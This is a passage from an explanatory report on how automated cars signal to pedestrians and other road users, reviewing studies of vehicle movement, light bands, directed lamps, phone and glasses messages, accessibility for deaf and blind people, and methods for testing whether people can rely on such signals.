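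In two versions, the car slowed from 20 to 3 km/h in three seconds and kept rolling, which left about six seconds to cross. Four other versions broke the conventions of driving. In two, the car lurched forward whenever the participant looked at it. In the third, it sped up when the participant was in its lane and looking away. In the fourth, it copied the participant's movements after a short delay, so it came closer when they did. Most of the remaining versions used a steady speed or a preset change of speed.

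Participants were most likely to think that the car had reacted to them when it slowed to a crawl or lurched strangely, and much less likely when it drove at a steady speed. Because both slowing and lurching seemed to be responses, people can infer from a car's movement that it has perceived them without learning whether it will yield.

In the two most hostile versions, fewer participants thought that the car was reacting to them. One concluded that it must have stopped for something else, since it then accelerated into the participant's path. People didn't consider that a car might drive at them deliberately, and often attributed such behaviour to negligence. A car that speeds up towards someone therefore looks as if it hasn't detected them, which is a useful warning if they are still on the kerb.

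Schmidt and colleagues also compared three cars that would all arrive after eight seconds and reached the same speed of 15 km/h. The car that accelerated from 1 km/h surprised twice as many participants as either of the others, although several attributed their surprise to its slow start. The researchers had encouraged people to cross when they could, and participants crossed ahead of the car in 82% of the encounters that allowed it. Their willingness to cross is weak evidence of what they would do in front of a real car, but their explanations of the cars' behaviour are still informative.

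Designers have also tried to turn less familiar movements into signals. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) describes an experiment by Sripada and colleagues (2021) in which 1,104 people watched videos of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to show that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian slightly increased people's expectation that the car would stop, but few understood the shift as a signal. Many thought the car was steering around them, or that the driver or the hardware had made a mistake.

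Human drivers edge forward to show that they want to go first. When an automated car does this, according to de Winter and Dodou, people may wonder whether a driver has made a mistake or an engineer has programmed the car to imitate a driver. Edging forward also brings the car closer to someone who may already be stepping out. It is a poor way to ask for priority when that person can't tell how far the car will go.

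### Cars that plan around a person's intentions

A car's movement could also respond to what a pedestrian is about to do. The planning software by Varga and colleagues predicts how fast she will walk with this formula:

walking speed = normal speed / (1 + e^(c − m))

Here m is how many seconds after the pedestrian the car would reach the point where their paths cross, and c is higher for more cautious people. If c is 2, the software predicts that a pedestrian with four seconds to spare will walk at 88% of her normal speed, and one with no time to spare will walk at 12%. The software then chooses the acceleration that best balances comfort, the car's preferred speed and distance from the pedestrian.

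The software also uses a number between 0 and 1 to represent how strongly she intends to cross. Until she enters the crossing area, the software multiplies both the penalty for coming close to her and the minimum distance by this number. If she stands still, the number shrinks, so that she and the car don't wait for each other indefinitely.

This gives a pedestrian influence over the car, but only if the software estimates her intention correctly. If it rates her intention at 0.2, it allows only a fifth of the normal distance. Someone who hesitates because she doesn't know whether the car has seen her gradually loses her priority. A detection message is meant to prevent this misunderstanding.

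Varga and colleagues tested this with 25 people in front of a projected street. Participants used a joystick to show how strongly they intended to cross, so the software didn't have to infer this from their posture. The researchers compared the predictive software with a simpler set of rules that also used people's intentions, and with a cautious version that ignored intentions and stopped for anyone near the road. Participants hesitated at the roadside before either crossing or letting the car pass.

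| Average | Cautious version | Simple rules | Predictive software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration when the person crossed first | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Duration when the car went first | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
| Rating out of 15 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

A few very long encounters raised the first average for the predictive software, mainly when people hesitated halfway across and the car kept changing its speed. Both versions that used intentions also left smaller safety margins. Their average time to collision was about 8 seconds, compared with more than 40 for the cautious version. The formula exaggerates this difference because it gives a stopped car an extremely long time to collision.

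Of the 24 people who gave a preference, 14 chose the simple rules and five chose each of the other two versions. One person who preferred the cautious car said it always seemed to look out for them.

Some participants weren't sure whether the car had recognised them, even though two of the three versions received participants' intentions directly from the joystick and adjusted the car's speed accordingly. So a car can respond correctly to a person who can't tell that it has. Varga and colleagues suggest adding a signal that the car has detected the person, but they didn't test one.

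### What each kind of signal demands of the viewer

Research on separate signals focuses mainly on lights and displays. The next table lists how many publications Tran and colleagues found on each main type of signal and what a person has to do to use it.

| Signal | Publications | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lights, such as bands around the car or a brake light at the front | 163 | Learn the code beforehand, and tell the signal apart from other lights |
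| Displays with words or symbols | 153 | Be close enough to read them, and know the language or symbol |
| Eyes, faces and other human features | 47 | See the expression or where the eyes point, and guess what follows from it |
| Sounds | 44 | Hear them over the traffic, and work out which car they come from |
| Projections on the road | 37 | Look at the road surface, in light and weather that leave the image visible |
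| Phones, augmented-reality glasses and other devices | 27 | Carry a device that works with the car |

Words need the least explanation, but people can read them only from a limited distance. Someone with standard eyesight can barely read letters about 6 centimetres high at 40 metres, and someone with half that acuity needs letters twice as tall. Short words and red lamps can also be ambiguous, because they could describe what the car will do or tell the pedestrian what to do. De Winter and Dodou report that people have misunderstood "GO" for this reason.

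Many designers favour cyan for the signal light because, unlike red and green, it has no established meaning in traffic. But some shades of cyan look green, and people who mistake the light for green may think they have permission to cross.

Eyes on a car give pedestrians a cue they already know how to read. Chang and colleagues put eyes on a car in 2017, and Jaguar demonstrated "Virtual Eyes" meant to reassure pedestrians. A car's eyes can also be much larger than a driver's, which makes their movement easier to see from a distance. If a car's pupil moves 5 centimetres when the gaze turns, the movement covers about four arcminutes at 40 metres, and a person with good eyesight can make out details of about one arcminute. The half-centimetre movement of a human iris covers less than half an arcminute. But eyes that follow a pedestrian show only that the car has located her. She may mistake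 their gaze for an offer to let her cross, as people sometimes do with drivers.

According to de Winter and Dodou, De Clercq and colleagues (2019) tested four displays for cars: a smile, a front brake light, the word "WALK" and a moving strip of LEDs. Participants in a virtual environment held down a button while they felt safe to cross. All four displays helped them tell which cars were stopping, and 23 of 28 people ranked having no display last. But only the text made sense without practice, so people had to learn what the smile meant, as they did with the two light signals.

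The timing of the signal also mattered. The car always began to brake 35 metres from the participant, but the display changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres to show that the car was yielding. People benefited most when it changed at 50 metres, which was 15 metres before the car began to brake. At 50 km/h, the car would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds, about as long as a pedestrian may need to notice smooth braking once it starts.

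### A field trial with a BMW i3s

The interACT project put its signals on a BMW i3s, a small electric car. *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022) reports a trial in which 30 people encountered the car on the private grounds of the Technical University of Munich, which other people and vehicles also used. Covers hid the driver and a second experimenter, who operated the lights. Participants thought they were testing the accuracy of GPS tracking.

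Each participant met the car 12 times, three times with each of these arrangements:

- no signal
- a cyan light band around the car that pulsed slowly to show that it was yielding
- the same band with only a short section lit, which followed the participant to show that the car had detected them
- the pulsing band together with a lamp aimed at the participant

The car approached at 20 km/h. When it was 7 metres away, it began to brake and any signal came on, and it stopped at 4 metres. The researchers timed from that moment until the participant started to cross.

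| Signal | Average time until the participant started to cross |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 s |
| Pulsing band | 1.41 s |
| Pulsing band and aimed lamp | 1.54 s |
| Section that followed the participant | 1.71 s |

People were significantly faster with either of the two arrangements that included the pulsing band than with no signal, but not with the detection message alone. *Go Ahead, Please!* suggests that people needed time to work out from "I saw you" what the car would do. That fits the earlier evidence that intent messages are more useful, although the three signals didn't differ significantly from one another.

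If the car did stop within those 3 metres, it came to rest after about 1.1 seconds, so participants started to cross, on average, 1.2 seconds after it stopped when it had no signal and 0.3 seconds after when the band pulsed. The light mostly saved them time while the car was stationary, when movement can't show whether it will stay put. Saving time this way is relatively safe, provided that the car does wait.

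In interviews with 29 participants, 16 mentioned braking as a reason they knew what the car would do next, and 11 mentioned the signals. Nearly all had noticed both versions of the light band, but only 13 had noticed the aimed lamp, and three took it for a camera. Some called the cyan lights green.

The 0.9-second gain is encouraging, but it comes from one easy situation. The car stopped every time, so people could learn to cross regardless of the lights. Most participants were students, all were 30 or younger, and the researchers could use data from only one of the two places where they had staged encounters. The degrees of freedom in the published analysis imply that it covers 23 people.

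Other interACT trials found smaller or different effects. On a test track in Munich, the signals made no significant difference to when people crossed. In a Leeds simulator, people started to cross sooner with the pulsing band than with no signal, and sooner still when the car flashed its headlights. The researchers thought this was simply because people were used to flashing headlights.

### Whether cars need separate signals at all

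De Winter and Dodou consider whether external interfaces are, in the words of their subtitle, a "gimmick or necessity". They give three arguments against the interfaces and five in favour, and leave the question open.

The first argument against a separate signal is that pedestrians can already rely on the vehicle's movement. Drivers seldom gesture, pedestrians often can't see the driver, and Moore and colleagues (2019) found that people usually crossed in front of an apparently driverless car with hardly any change in how they walked. De Winter and Dodou answer that people do look at drivers when cars are moving slowly. In a car park, Uttley and colleagues (2020) found that pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Drivers tended either to stop or to carry on when the pedestrian had looked at them, and were more likely to slow down without stopping when the pedestrian hadn't.

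Movement can also mislead people. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) analysed 56 crashes at European intersections in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. In 36 of them, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. A reliable signal might have corrected some of these mistakes. As de Winter and Dodou acknowledge, a car that reliably detected people and braked for them might also have prevented some of the crashes, so the crashes show a need for one or the other.

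Critics also object that there is no agreement on what a signal should look like. By mid-2019, researchers and companies had proposed 70 designs. People can't learn 70 designs, and two cars might signal to the same pedestrian at once. Movement has no common standard either, as the misunderstood sideways shifts show, but the objection is weaker against familiar driving because people have a lifetime's practice with ordinary braking and none with light bands.

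The third argument is that signals distract people, confuse them or make them too trusting. In busy traffic, pedestrians often failed to notice the light strip that Cefkin and colleagues (2019) tested. That reduces the worry about distraction, but a signal can't help people who don't notice it. Supporters reply that people get used to new signals after a few encounters. But people in a hurry may still fall back on intuition, and people also come to trust a signal too much as they get used to it.

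The strongest argument for a separate signal is that an automated car's software plans the next few seconds of driving, and a signal could show part of that plan before the car acts on it. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", since a human driver has no convenient way to announce that she is about to slow down. The experiment by De Clercq and colleagues supports this argument, but the benefit comes just when the pedestrian can't yet check the signal against the car's movement.

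People also say they want signals, which is a good reason to test them but doesn't show that they work. Monzel and colleagues (2021) fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. The 197 staff they questioned reported good experiences more often than bad ones. Forke and colleagues (2021) asked 30 people who had met an automated shuttle about its signals. Seventeen considered the signals necessary, and 16 said they made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

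A signal can also confirm that the car has recognized a request, which braking alone can't do. In a virtual reality study by Epke and colleagues (2021), people gestured to a car to show that they wanted to cross the road. When the car displayed "I SEE YOU", they could stop gesturing sooner. Such a message could replace part of what people get from eye contact with a driver, if the car's response depends on the gesture.

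The two sides mostly have different encounters in mind. The critics are right about a car that brakes visibly for someone who is watching it, but the supporters have a better case when the car hasn't begun to brake, is crawling or has already stopped.

### What a review of 620 publications found

Tran and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a much larger body of work. They searched four databases in July 2025, followed up references in earlier reviews and ended up with 620 publications, 563 of them mainly about external interfaces. The first author screened every record twice, and a second author checked a tenth of them. To find out what researchers agree on, the team compared the conclusions of the 55 earlier reviews they had found.

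According to Tran and colleagues, the reviews agree that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some form of interaction, that a vehicle's movement communicates a lot but can't resolve every ambiguity, and that messages should be simple. The reviews also agree that a vehicle should at least replace the acknowledgement people get from eye contact. But Tran and colleagues cite only three of the reviews for these points, so "broad agreement" may be an overstatement.

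The reviews disagree about whether cars need separate signals in addition to movement, and about which kind of signal is best. The results depend partly on how the signals are tested. Virtual reality studies tend to clearly favour signals, while trials with physical vehicles give mixed results. A pedestrian in virtual reality usually has only one car to watch and little else to do.

Tran and colleagues propose asking when, for whom and in what form signals are necessary, rather than whether they are necessary at all. They compare the dispute with an older one about audible signals at pedestrian crossings. Even American organisations representing blind people disagreed about whether audible signals were necessary. People then debated which junctions should have them, who would benefit and what they should sound like.

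This approach is useful because an average over many encounters can hide a signal's value. If a light saves people a second in one encounter out of ten and does nothing in the other nine, researchers studying ordinary crossings will find an average gain of a tenth of a second and may dismiss the light.

The evidence is uneven, though, and is strongest on "when", because several experiments vary a car's speed, braking or distance. On "for whom", Tran and colleagues suggest that children, older people and people with disabilities may need more explicit signals, but only 30 publications focused on age and 11 on disability, compared with 424 on pedestrians in general. On form, the team recommends a small set of signals common to all vehicles, with optional additions for places such as shared spaces. Companies have already narrowed the choice, mostly to simple lights and sounds.

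### When the signal and the movement conflict

As with a detection lamp, a yielding signal that fails to appear usually only delays the pedestrian, but one that appears on a car that keeps going may lead her to step into the road.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested a false yielding signal in virtual reality, according to de Winter and Dodou. Participants repeatedly met cars whose LED strip lit up to show that the car would stop. At the 19th encounter, the strip lit up but the car kept its speed. Many stepped into the road anyway, and some collided with the car.

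Their behaviour was understandable, because a strip that is wrong once in 50 encounters has a 70% chance of being right 18 times in a row. People therefore can't rely on ordinary experience to reveal such a fault. A real car could produce the same conflict without any broken part, for example if it signalled that it was stopping for someone further down the road but hadn't detected the person in front of it.

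When a car is close and clearly pulling away, people seem to follow its movement, as they did in the eye contact experiment by Onkhar and colleagues. The most dangerous time is earlier, when the car is far enough away that it could still stop even though it hasn't begun to brake. If the signal comes on 1.1 seconds before braking should begin, a person who trusts it could be 1.5 metres into the road before she can notice that the car isn't slowing down.

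There is little research on malfunctions, misleading signals, overtrust and similar problems. Of the 620 publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed, 14 dealt with them.

### A rule for choosing

A group of German researchers who drew on more than 40 user studies and expert workshops published 17 design principles in *Principles for External Human–Machine Interfaces* (Wilbrink, Cieler and colleagues, 2023). Two of them concern the choice between movement and signals: a car should drive in familiar ways, and its signals should never contradict its movement. Together with the experiments, they suggest this order of work:

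1. Make the car brake early and smoothly, and stop short of the person. The braking calculation shows how much sooner this gives her evidence, and participants in the i3s trial named braking more often than the lights. Nobody has established the best rate of deceleration for every speed and street.

2. Avoid inventing new meanings for movements. Few people understood the sideways shift in the experiment by Sripada and colleagues, and in virtual reality people took even a lurch towards them as a response to their presence.

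3. Add a signal where movement leaves a real doubt, mainly when the car is crawling, has stopped or is about to move off. The i3s trial supports a yielding signal on a car that is stopping. The case for a warning before the car moves off rests mostly on reasoning.

4. Let the signal come on before braking only if the car is already committed to stopping, and make the braking follow quickly. The experiment by De Clercq and colleagues shows what people gain from an early signal, and the one by Kaleefathullah and colleagues shows how it can endanger them. Wilbrink and colleagues accept early announcements if braking follows within "a narrow time span", but don't say how long that is. A cautious designer would start the signal and the braking together until tests show that a longer lead is safe.

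5. Leave the signal out if the company can't keep it consistent with the car's movement. People can still cross by watching the car, with more waiting and more doubt, whereas a false yielding signal can bring them into the road.

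## Reach the right person

A driver can single out one pedestrian by looking her in the eye, but a light on a bumper looks the same to everyone in front of the car. A pedestrian may therefore think a signal meant for someone else is for her, and step out in front of a car that hasn't detected her. Or she may think a signal meant for her is for someone else, and stand at the kerb while the car waits.

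*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviewed 54 papers published up to 2022. Thirty of them mentioned that it can be unclear whom a vehicle's signal is meant for, twice as many as mentioned information overload, the next most common concern about signals on busy streets. But only 16 of the 54 had studied signals with several vehicles or several pedestrians, and only one of those had done so on public roads.

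There is some evidence of both errors. Dey and colleagues (2021) tested four signals with two pedestrians in the scene. Signals that didn't single anyone out made participants more willing to cross, even when the car was stopping for the other person. Tran and colleagues also describe a study of light signals in a shared space, in which most participants noticed the signal but didn't think it was for them, even though nobody else was there.

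The first error is the dangerous one, and as with a false yielding signal, people seldom discover it from experience, because the car usually does stop for someone. Crowds also make an unlit lamp less useful as a warning. The earlier example assumed that a pedestrian the car had missed would see a light meant for someone nearby in 5% of encounters, but on a packed kerb she might see one nearly every time.

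### When the car is slowing for traffic

A person can misread a signal even when alone, because cars also slow down for other reasons. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, tested this in virtual reality with 30 people. They excluded one participant from the analysis because the car had hit that person in 17 of the 18 trials in which it didn't yield.

Participants stood beside a single-lane road. To their left, cars were queuing at a red light 34 metres away. Two cars approached from the right at 30 miles an hour, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them if they felt comfortable. As the first car passed, the second began to brake. In 24 of every 30 trials, it stopped 3 metres short of the participant's path. In the other six, it braked more gently and drove across that path to join the queue.

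Each person did 30 trials without a signal, 30 with the slowly pulsing cyan band from the interACT project, and 30 with flashing headlights. British drivers often flash their headlights to give way, although the Highway Code doesn't allow it. Each signal came on whenever the car started to brake, whatever the reason, and nobody told participants what it meant.

Participants had very little time to tell the two kinds of braking apart. The published speeds imply that the car heading for the queue reached their path after 3.8 seconds, travelling at about 17 miles an hour. Walking across the road takes three seconds, so they had to set off within 0.8 seconds to cross safely. By then, the positions of a yielding car and a queuing car differed by only 30 centimetres.

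Most people either set off at once, when the car was about 40 metres away, or waited until it had nearly stopped. The table shows how often they crossed between those two points, when the car's braking was ambiguous, and how often the queuing car hit them.

| Signal | Crossed with the car 6 to 39 m away: car yielding | Crossed with the car 6 to 39 m away: car joining the queue | Collisions in 174 queuing trials |
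|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
| Pulsing band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

Across the three conditions combined, people crossed at least twice as often in front of the yielding car as in front of the other car, so its movement helped them. The headlights made them more likely to cross in front of either car.

The 11 collisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they involved only five participants. Nine happened in the first or second queuing trial of a block. With practice, participants tended to cross immediately or not at all, but people shouldn't have to learn this through collisions on a real street.

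The pulsing band seems much safer, but probably only because participants didn't know what it meant. Lee and colleagues point out that when Kaleefathullah and colleagues explained a new light signal beforehand, people came to rely on it too much. If light bands become standard, people will learn what they mean, and a band that pulses every time a car slows down will mislead them as the headlights did. The band should pulse only when the car is yielding to a person, and even then, a person who sees it has to work out whether the car is yielding to her.

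### Signals aimed at one person

The interACT project tried to solve this problem by fitting its BMW with an aimed lamp whose light only people in the beam can see. Merat and colleagues report that people in the project's virtual reality studies started to cross sooner with directed lamps, projections on the road or light bands, and that the three differed little. But crossing times don't show whether a directed lamp avoids misleading the next person along.

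Geometry limits how precisely the lamp can single out one person. A pedestrian standing 3 metres to the side of the car's line of travel is 4 degrees off that line when she is 40 metres ahead and 17 degrees off when she is 10 metres ahead, so the lamp has to turn as the car approaches. It can easily separate people on opposite kerbs. But two people standing a metre apart along the same kerb, 20 metres ahead, are less than half a degree apart as seen from the car. A beam narrow enough to reach only one of them would be less than 20 centimetres wide at that distance, and a small tracking error would make it miss. In practice, the signal would reach a small group.

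A car needs several lamps to signal to several people, and pedestrians who meet several cars have to look for a lamp on each one. A lamp also can't stop people from following each other across the road. Chen and colleagues observed pedestrians on public roads and found that herd behaviour was common when people crossed in groups.

A display that marks the position of each person detected is visible to everyone, so a mother can check whether there is a mark for her child. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle—Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes a disc-shaped display that Verstegen and colleagues built in 2021. It is visible from all sides and uses eyes and dots to acknowledge several people or groups. But people have to work out which mark is theirs, and the marks for people standing next to each other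 on a kerb will almost overlap. If a group gets only one dot, its members can't tell whether the software has counted each of them. When there are several cars, each person has to find their mark on every display.

A projection on the road avoids some of this difficulty because it can show where the car will stop, which is useful to everyone in front of it. In Dey and colleagues' experiment with two pedestrians, participants preferred it to the other signals. It works less well on roads with several lanes, because a zebra crossing projected by one car may lead someone into the next lane, where another car isn't stopping. Holländer and colleagues found that when each car gave its own signal, such as a projected crossing, participants stood longer in the first lane while they waited for the second to clear.

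Colley and colleagues have tested an "omniscient narrator", a car that changes its message according to its information about the surrounding traffic. This might keep people from walking into traffic in the next lane, but the company that makes the car would then be vouching for the behaviour of other people's cars.

### Messages to phones and glasses

A message on a personal device reaches only its owner, and the device can translate it into their language, enlarge the text or vibrate. In the glasses experiment by Tran and colleagues, 24 people used virtual reality to test augmented-reality glasses, which overlay images on the wearer's view, while crossing a busy two-way street without a marked crossing. They tapped the glasses to ask all nearby automated cars to let them cross. One version then coloured each yielding car green, another showed a single moving zebra crossing once all the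 cars were yielding, and a third did both. Participants also tried an ordinary push button for comparison.

The glasses seemed to reduce mental effort when they showed both each car's response and a clear overall signal. All 24 participants preferred sending a request to waiting for the cars to detect what they wanted. Unlike a lamp, such requests would replace the eye contact people use to ask a driver for priority.

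However, real streets have human drivers, who wouldn't receive the request, so a zebra crossing in the glasses would be safe only if the system had information about their cars too. All the participants were between 18 and 34 and had good or corrected eyesight and no mobility impairments. Their willingness to use such glasses depended on cost, privacy, liability, maintenance and the risk of faults. Current glasses also have a narrow field of view, lose track of their position outdoors and show faint images in sunlight.

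A car that sends a message to a phone has to match the phone to the right person. If the phone's position is off by a metre or two, friends standing side by side could get each other's messages. The message may also mean only that the car has received the phone's position by radio, not that its sensors have detected the owner. Receiving the position can still help someone hidden behind a van, if the car's planning software uses it.

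Someone without a device gets no message whether or not the car has detected her. She never chose to deal with the car, so it's hard to justify making her buy, charge and carry equipment to find out what it will do. A personal device is therefore a reasonable addition to other signals but a poor replacement for them.

### People who can't see or hear the signal

Deaf people may lose more than others when a vehicle has no driver. Pecchini and Giuliani found that deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers and used gestures to make them slow down or stop (cited in Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*).

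Xu and colleagues first asked two focus groups to compare six visual signals. The 12 participants included deaf and hard-of-hearing people, researchers and a designer. They ranked a pulsing light bar first, with text and a pedestrian symbol close behind. A display that pointed at the pedestrian the car had detected came last, with an average rank of 5.5 out of 6.

A similar display did best in the earlier videos by Dey and colleagues, but there it appeared with a yielding signal, while the focus groups judged it by itself. The focus groups wanted a signal that changed when the car went from slowing to stopped, and the pointer didn't change at that moment.

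The team then tested a light strip, alone or combined with text or a symbol, in virtual reality with 32 people, 16 of whom were deaf or hard of hearing. In half of the conditions, a voice also announced when the car was slowing down and when it had stopped. Participants stepped into the road after an average of 7.1 seconds without a visual signal and 6.0 to 6.4 seconds with one. The voice made people feel safer and trust the car more, but it didn't change when they crossed.

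All 16 hearing participants heard the voice, compared with nine of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants. None of the four who used British Sign Language could make out the words, although two heard a sound and could match it to the written text. One of the other two heard the message when the researchers replayed it through a headset. Xu and colleagues suspect that concentrating on the crossing had stopped this participant from noticing it the first time, so a listening test at a desk may overestimate what people hear at the kerb. Text doesn't fully solve the problem either, because some signers prefer a language other than English.

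Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for 5.0 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for the others. The researchers suggest that the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were being cautious, but this group was also 20 years older on average, which could explain part of the difference.

Blind people need signals they can hear, which many deaf people can't use. In a workshop by Colley and colleagues (2020), blind and low-vision people preferred speech to other sounds, and a later virtual reality test suggested that longer spoken messages could reduce mental effort. Merat and colleagues report that people who had met the CityMobil2 shuttles generally preferred lights and beeps to text and spoken words, so a designer who followed majority opinion would miss blind and low-vision people's preference for speech.

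Speech also carries in every direction, and a blind person can't see which car is speaking or whom it has stopped for. When two cars spoke at once in another experiment by Colley and colleagues, some participants heard only one message or an echo. "I'm stopped" is dangerous to someone who can't tell which lane it comes from, so a spoken message should at least identify the car's lane or direction, though nobody seems to have established the best wording.

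Other groups have different needs. In an online study by Haimerl and colleagues that included people with intellectual disabilities, sound alone did worse than visual signals or the two combined. Asha and colleagues designed signals with one wheelchair user, which is a good way to find problems but can't show how common they are.

The obvious way to reach people who can't perceive one kind of signal is to give the same message in more than one form. Dey and colleagues (2024) found no overall advantage for light and sound together over either alone, but they averaged over all their participants, so the result is weak evidence about people who can perceive only one of the two. The signals must also switch on together. In an experiment by Mahadevan and colleagues, people disliked a combination of street lights, a hand on the car and a phone alert because they had to wait for all three.

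The evidence on children is the thinnest. Children still have to learn what light bands mean, though designers often choose them partly because they require no reading. Seven of the 32 adults in the study by Xu and colleagues treated the walking figure as a traffic sign, and some took it as advice to cross. Children who have learned to walk at a green figure on traffic lights may well do the same when they see one on a car, even if the car is showing it to someone else. Until tests with children show otherwise, a company should assume that they won't understand its signal, and should make its cars slow down early for them.

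### The same light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

If pedestrians, cyclists and drivers each needed their own signal, a car would have to show several at once. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether one signal could serve all three groups. Forty people aged 21 to 30 took each role in virtual reality, walking across a road, riding a stationary bicycle and sitting at a steering wheel. The automated car had a cyan band on all four sides that pulsed when the car yielded.

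With the band, people in all three roles felt safer and trusted the car more. Their average safety rating rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3. What they did varied more:

| Role | Situation | Average time before entering the road or junction with the band |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Crossing in front of the car | No significant difference |
| Driver | Turning left at a junction where each car had to wait for another | 1.3 s shorter |
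| Cyclist | Riding straight on while the car waited to turn right across the cycle path | 1.4 s longer |

The longer time cyclists took could mean that they were being careful or confused. They also felt less safe than people in the other two roles and trusted the car less than pedestrians did. The bicycle simulator's slow brakes may have contributed. Another possible reason is that a cyclist approaching a junction has less time to interpret a light than a pedestrian at the kerb, and some participants complained that the signal came too late. Colley and colleagues suggest starting it three to five seconds before the car arrives.

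Colley and colleagues conclude that different road users don't need different signals, but their results support only the narrower claim that one light can reassure people in each role when the car is yielding to them. The researchers didn't compare the light with a signal designed for cyclists, and the car never drove on or yielded to somebody else. Participants also read beforehand that the strip would blink when the vehicle "intends to let you cross". This told them whom the light was for, which people on a real street have to work out.

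### Two pedestrians and a cyclist

Suppose a car is driving on the right along a two-way street without a marked crossing. Ana is waiting on the right-hand kerb and Ben on the left, while Chloe is cycling behind the car. The car has detected Ana and Chloe but not Ben, who is standing partly behind a parked van. It stops for Ana. The table shows what each of them would see and conclude under three designs.

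| | Pulsing band on all four sides | The same band, plus a roof display that marks each person detected | Messages to phones, without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sees the band pulse and correctly concludes that the car is stopping for her | Also sees a mark pointing at her, and is more confident | Reads that the car is stopping for her |
| Ben | Sees the same pulse and wrongly concludes that the car is stopping for him | Sees no mark on his side; waits if he knows what this means, and otherwise makes the same mistake | Gets no message, sees the car stop and has to guess why |
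| Chloe | Sees the pulse and the brake lights, and may think that the car is letting her pass | Sees a mark pointing back at her, but doesn't learn why the car has stopped | Reads that the car has stopped for someone who is crossing, and stays behind it |

If each lane is 3.5 metres wide and Ana and Ben start walking at the same moment, Ana crosses the car's lane in 2.5 seconds while Ben crosses the opposite lane. He then steps in front of the car just as Ana leaves its path and it is free to drive off. Chloe may be overtaking on that side at the same time. The sensors will probably have detected Ben by then, since he is no longer behind the van, but he set out believing they already had.

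The roof display gives Ben the best warning if he understands it and is standing alone. If the car has detected a friend next to him, he'll probably mistake the friend's mark for his own. The phone messages are the only design that tells Chloe what she needs to know, but she would have to read them while cycling. Ben would get no message if the car missed him, but he would also get none if he had left his phone at home.

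None of the three designs reliably keeps Ben out of the road, so the car also has to allow for people who misread its signal. If the car waited another 2.5 seconds after Ana left its lane, Ben would have time to cross that lane too.

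## Test whether people can rely on the message

Ben mistook Ana's signal for his own and stepped in front of a car that hadn't detected him. Before its cars reach the street, a company can find out how often people make such mistakes, but only if its tests include cars that don't stop for the participant. The Munich trial of the BMW i3s couldn't show whether the car's lights would ever cause such a mistake, because the car always stopped.

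### State the decision and the right answer

A test should start from a specific decision rather than a vague question like whether people understand the light. For example, it could test whether a person at an unmarked crossing should step out in front of a car that is 40 metres away and doing 30 miles an hour. This has a right answer in each encounter, so researchers can count mistakes.

The test then needs all the kinds of encounter that people will meet on the street, including those in which the car hasn't perceived them:

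| Encounter | Detection message | Yielding signal | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car perceives her and yields | On | On | Walk |
| The car perceives her and drives on | On | Off | Wait |
| The car misses her and drives on | Off | Off | Wait |
| The car misses her but stops for someone else | On, for the other person | On, for the other person | Wait, because the car may move off once the other person is clear |
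| A fault turns the signal on and the car drives on | On | On | Wait |

The mix of encounters also matters, because if the car yields nine times out of ten, participants soon learn to walk without looking at the signal. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) used a better mix. In every 12 ordinary encounters, the car yielded six times with its light on and twice with the light off, and it drove on four times with the light off. An unlit car could therefore yield or drive on, as on a street where only some cars have lights.

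A company should test the signal on people who have had it explained to them, like these participants, and on people who haven't, like those in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because both groups will encounter its cars.

### Measure more than crossing time

Four measures cover most of what a company needs to know:

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start crossing | Time from a fixed point, such as the start of braking, until she enters the road | It also falls when people stop checking the car |
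| Unsafe crossings | Count the people who are in the car's path when it arrives, or who escape only because it brakes hard | They are rare, so a small test may find none |
| Comprehension | Pause the scene and ask what the car will do next, and for whom | People may guess from the car's movement |
| Felt control | Ask whether she could have changed what happened | A signal can reassure her without giving her any influence |

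Researchers most often measure how soon people cross, which is easy to misread. People may cross sooner because they understand the car sooner or because they no longer look at it. Kaleefathullah and colleagues turned the light on a second before the car began to brake for one group and a second after for the other. People with the early light entered the road earlier, so a company that looked only at crossing times would choose it. But both groups were equally likely to walk out the first time the light was wrong.

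Slower crossing can also be a good result. Someone with a bad knee who learns that the car will wait for her may take her time.

Researchers need to measure felt control separately from crossing behavior, because participants in the interACT simulation felt more control when the driver was attentive, even though they crossed no differently. However, people can feel more control without having any more. To check for this, researchers could put the same signal on two cars, one that responds to a raised hand and one that ignores it. If participants report equal control over both, their ratings don't reflect whether the car responds to them.

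### Separate better judgement from boldness

A signal can get more people to cross in front of yielding cars in two ways. It can help them tell which cars are yielding, or it can make them readier to walk in front of any car. Psychologists separate the two by counting hits and false alarms. Here a hit is a crossing in front of a car that yields, and a false alarm is a crossing in front of a car that doesn't. Two formulas turn these rates into a measure of judgement, d′, and a measure of caution, c:

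d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means people tell the cars apart better, and a lower c means they are bolder.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a car slowed either for the participant or for a queue at a red light, provides suitable numbers. These are the crossings that people began while the car was 6 to 39 metres away:

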